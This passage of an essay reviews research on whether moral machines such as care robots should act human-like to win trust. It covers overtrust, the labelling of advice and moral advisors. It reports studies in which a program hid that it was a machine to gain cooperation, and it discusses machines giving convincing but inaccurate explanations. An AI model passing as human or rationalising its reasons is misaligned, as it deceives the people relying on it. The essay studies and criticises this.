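Aharoni and colleagues then told participants that a computer had written one text in each pair and asked them to pick it out. Their accuracy was well above chance. The researchers suggested that participants may have recognised GPT-4's answers partly because they seemed better than a person's. If so, the texts that people trusted most were not the most human-like, which casts some doubt on the claim that machines gain trust by resembling humans.

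### When people know or suspect a machine

In *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), Garcia, Qian and Palminteri asked 230 people to read moral judgements written by humans and by language models, say how far they agreed with each, and guess which ones a machine had written. Participants generally preferred the models' judgements, but they agreed less with a judgement when they thought a machine had written it. The guess may have lowered their agreement, or they may have guessed that a machine wrote the judgements they already disliked.

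An experiment can separate these possibilities by giving the same words different labels. Myers and Everett did this with scripted advice, and participants trusted it less when it supposedly came from an artificial advisor. Real model advice may therefore gain trust through its quality and lose some through its label. The blind experiments compared different texts, while Myers and Everett changed only the label, so these studies can't show which effect is larger. Researchers could find out by taking real advice from a model and a columnist and labelling each as human for some readers and artificial for others.

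These experiments also used either models without the long reasoning that is now common or advice that researchers had written, so they do not show whether people would trust a model more for reasoning before it answers. A reader who sees three careful paragraphs about the pills in the jam cannot tell whether the model wrote them before or after it reached its verdict.

People can also follow advice without rating its source highly. In *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl found that ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against it. They showed its arguments to 767 Americans, who then judged the switch or the footbridge case. Some participants read that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a human moral advisor. The advice shifted participants' judgements towards its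 recommendation even when they knew a chatbot had written it. Yet 80% said they would have judged the case the same way without it.

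## Should designers make machines behave like humans in order to win trust?

ChatGPT's effect on people's moral judgements shows that a machine can gain influence it does not deserve, so a designer who finds a way to win trust still has to decide whether to use it. If a sympathetic voice and a thoughtful pause made residents trust the care robot more, whether the robot should have these features would depend on what they led residents to believe and on whether the robot was trustworthy.

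### The case for human-like machines

Kuipers argued that cooperation depends on trust, and that people trust those who follow shared norms. If a robot follows the norms of the care home, residents and staff know roughly what to expect and don't have to learn a separate morality for machines. The computer scientist Matthias Scheutz made a stronger claim, writing that the only way to minimise harm to people is to build robots that resolve moral situations "in human-like ways" (quoted in van Wynsberghe and Robbins, *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, 2018).

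There is also the practical argument that a machine can do no good if people refuse to use it. Bonnefon and Rahwan warn that people may opt out of machines whose values differ from their own, and so lose the benefits. Suppose one robot prevents 90% of medication errors among the residents who use it, but only 40% of residents accept it. If errors are evenly spread, it prevents 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of all errors. A robot that prevents only 70% of errors among its users, but that 80% of residents accept, would prevent 56%.

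The calculation favours the more acceptable robot only because both robots do more good than harm. If a robot caused more errors than it prevented, each additional resident who accepted it would make things worse.

People may also approve of one kind of machine but want another for themselves. Indurkhya (2019), in *Is morality the last frontier for machines?*, cites research on self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good. People approved of such cars but would rather buy one that prioritized its passengers. A manufacturer that cared only about acceptance would therefore build cars that put their passengers before the greater good.

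### Trust that a machine does not deserve

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject public trust as a reason for building artificial moral agents. They point out that people accept many things that are not acceptable, such as phone software that tracks where they go. They also ask whether the public should trust the algorithm, the designers or the way the designers develop robots. Somebody would have to open the algorithm to scrutiny, and the designers would need a code of conduct. The development process would need standards and certificates, like Fairtrade's for food, but none of these measures requires a robot to reason about morality.

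Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also see an inconsistency in the case for robots with moral competence. Some researchers say that robots need this competence because nobody can predict what complex robots will do, yet they expect the public to trust these robots. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would rather make machines safe by ordinary means, such as the guard on a lawnmower. They call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

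Formosa and Ryan (2020), in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that people can trust the robot, its designers and the development process. They distinguish trust based on predictability from trust based on understanding why someone acts. These correspond roughly to capacity trust and moral trust. Giving a machine moral principles could increase the second kind of trust but reduce the first. An ordinary bomb explodes unless it is faulty, but a weapon with ethical limits might not explode if it detected a child nearby, so its user would find it harder to predict.

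Formosa and Ryan therefore conclude that trust does not settle whether to build artificial moral agents. Sison and Redín (2021) side with the critics in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, but they take a similar view on this point, calling the argument from trust ambivalent and weak.

They disagree more about whether safety is enough. Formosa and Ryan argue that safety is not enough when a machine could cause harm by doing nothing, when one person's safety conflicts with another's, or when safety conflicts with another value. The resident who refuses her medicine is an example of the last case, because a robot designed only for safety would keep pressing her to take it. Sison and Redín answer that people do not have to put machines in such situations and could require a human to decide. That would work for the doctor's order about the jam, which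 can wait for a nurse. But calling the nurse whenever the resident refuses something would reduce her privacy, so the robot's designers would still have made a moral choice.

Formosa and Ryan make the stronger case, but it supports machines that take moral considerations into account, not machines that resemble people. A robot could respect a refusal by applying a rule like MedEthEx's and still look and sound like a pill dispenser.

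People can also trust a machine far too much. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had people interact with a robot in a non-emergency task. They then filled the building with artificial smoke, set off the fire alarm and watched whether people followed the robot. All 26 participants did, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, said afterwards that the more important question might be how to stop people trusting rescue robots too much.

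The experiment shows that people can follow a robot after seeing it fail, at least under pressure. The researchers varied how well the robot had performed, not how human it seemed, so the result does not show that resemblance to humans causes overtrust. Still, if people overlook a robot's failures so easily, a designer should hesitate before adding features whose only purpose is to increase trust.

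Carli and Najjar (2021), in *Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics*, criticise the assumption that people must trust a robot before they will use it. This assumption leads researchers to look for ways to increase trust without asking how much is appropriate. Carli and Najjar warn that people may give robots tasks beyond their abilities, take more risks, or come to see robots as more than objects. They also think that a designer who sets out mainly to raise trust interferes with how people make up their minds. They suggest aiming for the minimum trust people need to use the robot effectively.

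### Cues that mislead people

A care robot that pauses before answering may lead a resident to think it is weighing her interests. Bonnefon and Rahwan argue that if people react well to a machine because they imagine it thinks as humans do, the machine's makers are deceiving them, at least by omission.

They do not object to every human-like cue. If a robot gives its real reasons, the impression that it Thinks Slow may be a harmless side effect of honesty. It also seems reasonable to choose the more convincing of two equally accurate explanations, but choosing a less accurate one is deceptive if users have reason to expect the most accurate one. Warning users that the machine sometimes rationalises would make this less deceptive, but nobody knows how the warning would affect trust.

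Formosa and Ryan compare a machine that pretends to have emotions to an actor. They see nothing wrong with the pretence as long as people know at some level that the emotion isn't real, but they make an exception for young children, who may not be able to tell the difference. The same exception should cover some care home residents, since a person with dementia may forget that the kind voice belongs to a machine. Another weakness in the comparison is that people may rely on a machine's advice about taking medicine, whereas theatre audiences do not usually rely on actors for such advice.

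A machine that disguises what it is can gain cooperation. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least fifty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either a human or a program. They told about half of them the truth about their partner and misled the rest. The program rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished prolonged defection.

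Participants cooperated 46% of the time with the program and 41% of the time with a human. But they cooperated about ten percentage points less if they believed that their partner was a program. If this penalty was the same for both kinds of partner, the averages imply roughly the following rates:

| Partner | Estimated cooperation |
|---|---|
| A program that people believed was human | 51% |
| A human whom people knew to be human | 46% |
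| A program that people knew to be a program | 41% |

The program did about five points better than a human when it hid that it was a program, and about five points worse when it disclosed this. Human pairs cooperated less as the game went on, so the openly identified program eventually caught up with them, but it never caught up with the disguised program. Participants also lost out, because those who cooperated more tended to earn more.

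Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tried to avoid the trade-off by telling another 190 people that they were playing with a program and that people do better if they treat it as human. This made almost no difference. The researchers then considered whether people might agree to be deceived for the sake of better cooperation, much as orchestras hold auditions behind a screen so the jury cannot see who is playing. A machine cannot ask someone for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a machine, so people would have to accept a general policy in advance.

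The comparison with auditions is weak, because the jury knows about the screen. Nature Middle East (2019) quotes a reply to the study from the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, who hopes people will have a right to know in most situations, or at least where the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. A robot that handles medicine would fall under that rule.

The experiment measured cooperation in a game, not trust in a moral decision, and participants could not talk to the program. In a newer experiment, reported in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people chatted with GPT-5.2 while playing the same kind of game, and cooperation was high. This experiment varied how often people could chat, not whether the machine disclosed what it was, so it does not show that the penalty for disclosure has disappeared. But it suggests that designers may be able to win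 cooperation without disguising the machine as a human.

### Should machines do better than people?

People make moral mistakes that nobody would want a machine to copy. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) describes several. People who fear an outcome think it more likely than it is. Racist intuitions distort the judgements of people who sincerely believe in equality, and low blood sugar can make someone who opposes violence more aggressive. Governments make such mistakes too. In the 1990s, they responded with military quarantines to outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India, but not to HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which caused more illness and death.

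Giubilini and Savulescu therefore propose an artificial moral advisor based on the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture them all at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. The advisor would also be impartial, unemotional and consistent, but it would gather only the relevant facts and would judge by its user's principles, within some basic limits.

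The user would enter those principles, or the software would work them out by asking questions. The software would then collect information and rank the options by how well they fit the principles. Its advice would take the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". For example, if the resident's daughter valued both honesty and her mother's health, the software might rank another conversation about the risks above hiding the pills.

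Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, reply that people do not have a stable set of principles to enter. They draw on the same theory of stored values and planning as Cushman, and argue that people construct their priorities to suit each situation. The daughter might put her mother's independence first on an ordinary day and her safety first after a fall. Giubilini and Savulescu might see this as inconsistency, but Liu and colleagues think people need this flexibility to deal with new situations. There is also no moment when the daughter could enter her "true" values free from bias.

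They add that deciding whether to follow the advice is itself a moral judgement, open to the biases the advisor is supposed to correct. People tend to accept information that suits their views and reject information that does not. An advisor that learned from these reactions might increasingly recommend what its user already wanted, and could strengthen her prejudices.

Liu and colleagues see more promise in an advisor for doctors, because medicine has many records, trained ethicists and a familiar set of principles. But past decisions may be poor examples to learn from, and doctors who rely on the advisor too much could lose some of their moral skill.

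These objections make it doubtful that an advisor would free people from bias, but they do not justify building the bias into a machine. If nurses respond more slowly to residents with foreign accents, a robot that learned from the nurses should not do the same, even if this would make it seem more human.

A harder objection is that nobody can call a machine morally better without a standard. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that this standard would have to consist of moral truths that people could know, and philosophers disagree about whether there are any. Formosa and Ryan answer with the example of a car that must either hit a child or swerve into a tree and kill its passenger. A human driver would react by instinct, whereas the car might have time to weigh moral considerations, which they think would be an improvement whether or not moral truths exist. The example shows that a machine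 can follow a better procedure, but people would still disagree about whether the car should swerve.

### Keeping responsibility with people

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that people own robots and are responsible for their existence and abilities. She believes robots should continue to serve people, and designers should not build them to be moral agents. Indurkhya reports a related demand that designers make it obvious that machines are machines, so that nobody treats them as moral agents.

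The danger is that people will blame the wrong party. Formosa and Ryan mention evidence that people treat robots as responsible even when they plainly are not. If the care robot gave a double dose and then apologised movingly, the family might get angry at it and forget the company that had not tested the dispenser.

Indurkhya raises two doubts about drawing a sharp line between humans and machines. One is that the two may gradually merge. For example, a man with a titanium arm and a memory implant might meet a stranger whom the implant wrongly identifies as someone who once beat him up. If he gives the stranger a light slap and the arm breaks the stranger's jaw, it is not obvious how to divide the responsibility between the man and the makers of the arm and the implant. But designers could still make a care robot look like a machine, even if a few cases are unclear.

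The other doubt concerns the argument that robots should not be fully autonomous because criminals can hack them. Indurkhya replies that criminals can also bribe or blackmail people, so being open to interference does not rule out moral agency. This is a fair reply, but it does not answer Bryson's concern about responsibility, because a court can punish a nurse who takes a bribe, while punishing a hacked robot would achieve nothing.

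Formosa and Ryan think law can hold people responsible even when a machine acts autonomously. Dog owners are liable for their dogs even though they don't control every movement, and regulators could make the manufacturers or owners of self-driving cars liable in a similar way. Some victims would still want a particular person punished, and compulsory insurance would not do that. But if the law is clear, responsibility need not depend entirely on what the machine looks like.

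Indurkhya is more concerned with how to make machines' decisions acceptable. Hospitals use fixed procedures to decide which patients to treat first. People accept these procedures when health workers follow them, but are more reluctant when a machine runs a similar one. Indurkhya concludes that machines must give explanations that people find psychologically compelling, not just logical. This could help the resident understand a decision, but it could also encourage the convincing but inaccurate explanations that worry Bonnefon and Rahwan.

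### Aiming at trustworthiness directly

Designers can try to make a machine deserve trust instead of trying to increase trust. Carli and Najjar point out that designers can build in trustworthiness and measure it, whereas trust depends partly on a person's history and emotions. Designers could work on the machine's competence, on reasons that people can inspect, and on calibrated trust, which means people trust the machine about as much as it deserves. How they do this depends on how the machine makes decisions.

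| Aim | Rationalist design | Intuitionist design | Combined design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable competence | Test whether it recognises the facts its rules refer to | Test it on reworded and unusual cases, and on people missing from its training data | Test whether the slow part steps in when the fast part is confidently wrong |
| Inspectable reasons | Show which rule applied and how the machine classified the situation | Show that changing the stated reason would change the verdict | Record which part made the decision and why |
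| Calibrated trust | Tell users which cases the rules do not cover | Report how much people disagreed about similar cases | Tell users when learning has changed how it decides |

Reasons are easiest to inspect in a rationalist design such as Dargasz's agent, but the rule does not help if the robot fails to recognise a refusal.

Designers can also make any machine more reliable by giving it less to do. Robbins calls this envelopment. A dishwasher works inside a closed box, where it cannot hit anyone. Formosa and Ryan object that self-driving cars would lose much of their value if they had to stay on separate roads. A care-home robot would lose less of its value under similar limits. It could hand out routine medicine and leave staff to handle refusals, provided that someone was always available.

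Calibration matters because a machine can be good at one task and poor at another. Suppose a correct decision by the robot has a benefit B, a mistake does harm H, and p is the probability that the decision is correct. Leaving the robot to decide alone is worthwhile, compared with a nurse doing the job at no extra cost, only if:

p × B > (1 − p) × H, which means p > H / (B + H)

If a mistake does four times as much harm as a correct decision does good, a nurse should rely on a robot only for tasks it gets right more than 80% of the time. Suppose that the robot gives routine doses correctly 99% of the time but recognises refusals only 70% of the time, and that the nurse believes it is right 90% of the time at both. She will leave both tasks to it, although it is reliable enough only to give doses. If a warmer voice raised her estimate to 95%, she would judge its dosing more accurately but overestimate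 its ability to recognise refusals even more. She needs separate figures for the two tasks. She also needs training with the robot, as Formosa and Ryan recommend.

A trustworthy machine may still fail to win trust. Carli and Najjar acknowledge that one person may distrust a robot that meets every technical standard while another trusts it. The practical argument for human-like machines therefore still has some merit, and designers have to decide which human-like features they can use honestly.

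### Verdicts, manner and looks

The arguments about deception and responsibility are not objections to human-like verdicts. When a robot refuses to hide pills in a resident's jam, the refusal does not make it seem human, and its makers remain responsible for what it does. The argument from human bias does apply to verdicts that people would reject as biased on reflection, but not to others. Designers still have good reason to follow widely shared norms, because people rely on those norms to cooperate.

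People can also trust a robot's verdicts too much. If the robot agrees with a family a hundred times, they may stop checking what it does. The remedy is to test the robot on unusual cases and tell the family how it performed, rather than to make it disagree with them more often.

Objections about deception apply to a human-like manner when it creates a false belief. A pause misleads the resident if it was added for effect, but not if the robot is checking the resident's records. "You seem upset" can be an accurate report of what the robot has detected, while "I know how you feel" is false if the robot feels nothing. Designers can therefore keep much of the human manner, including plain explanations and polite wording, without misleading anyone.

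A human-like face is harder to defend, because it can suggest feelings and responsibility that the robot lacks, and designers cannot correct that impression as easily as they can correct a sentence. It also does not improve the robot's decisions. These are good reasons to avoid a face that could pass for a person's, but not to forbid a simple, friendly face on a robot that is obviously a machine.

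The hardest case would be a resident who refused a safe and useful robot unless it misled her. The home could not ask for her consent at that moment without revealing the deception. It could ask residents when they moved in, but someone who agreed then might later develop dementia and be unable to change her mind.
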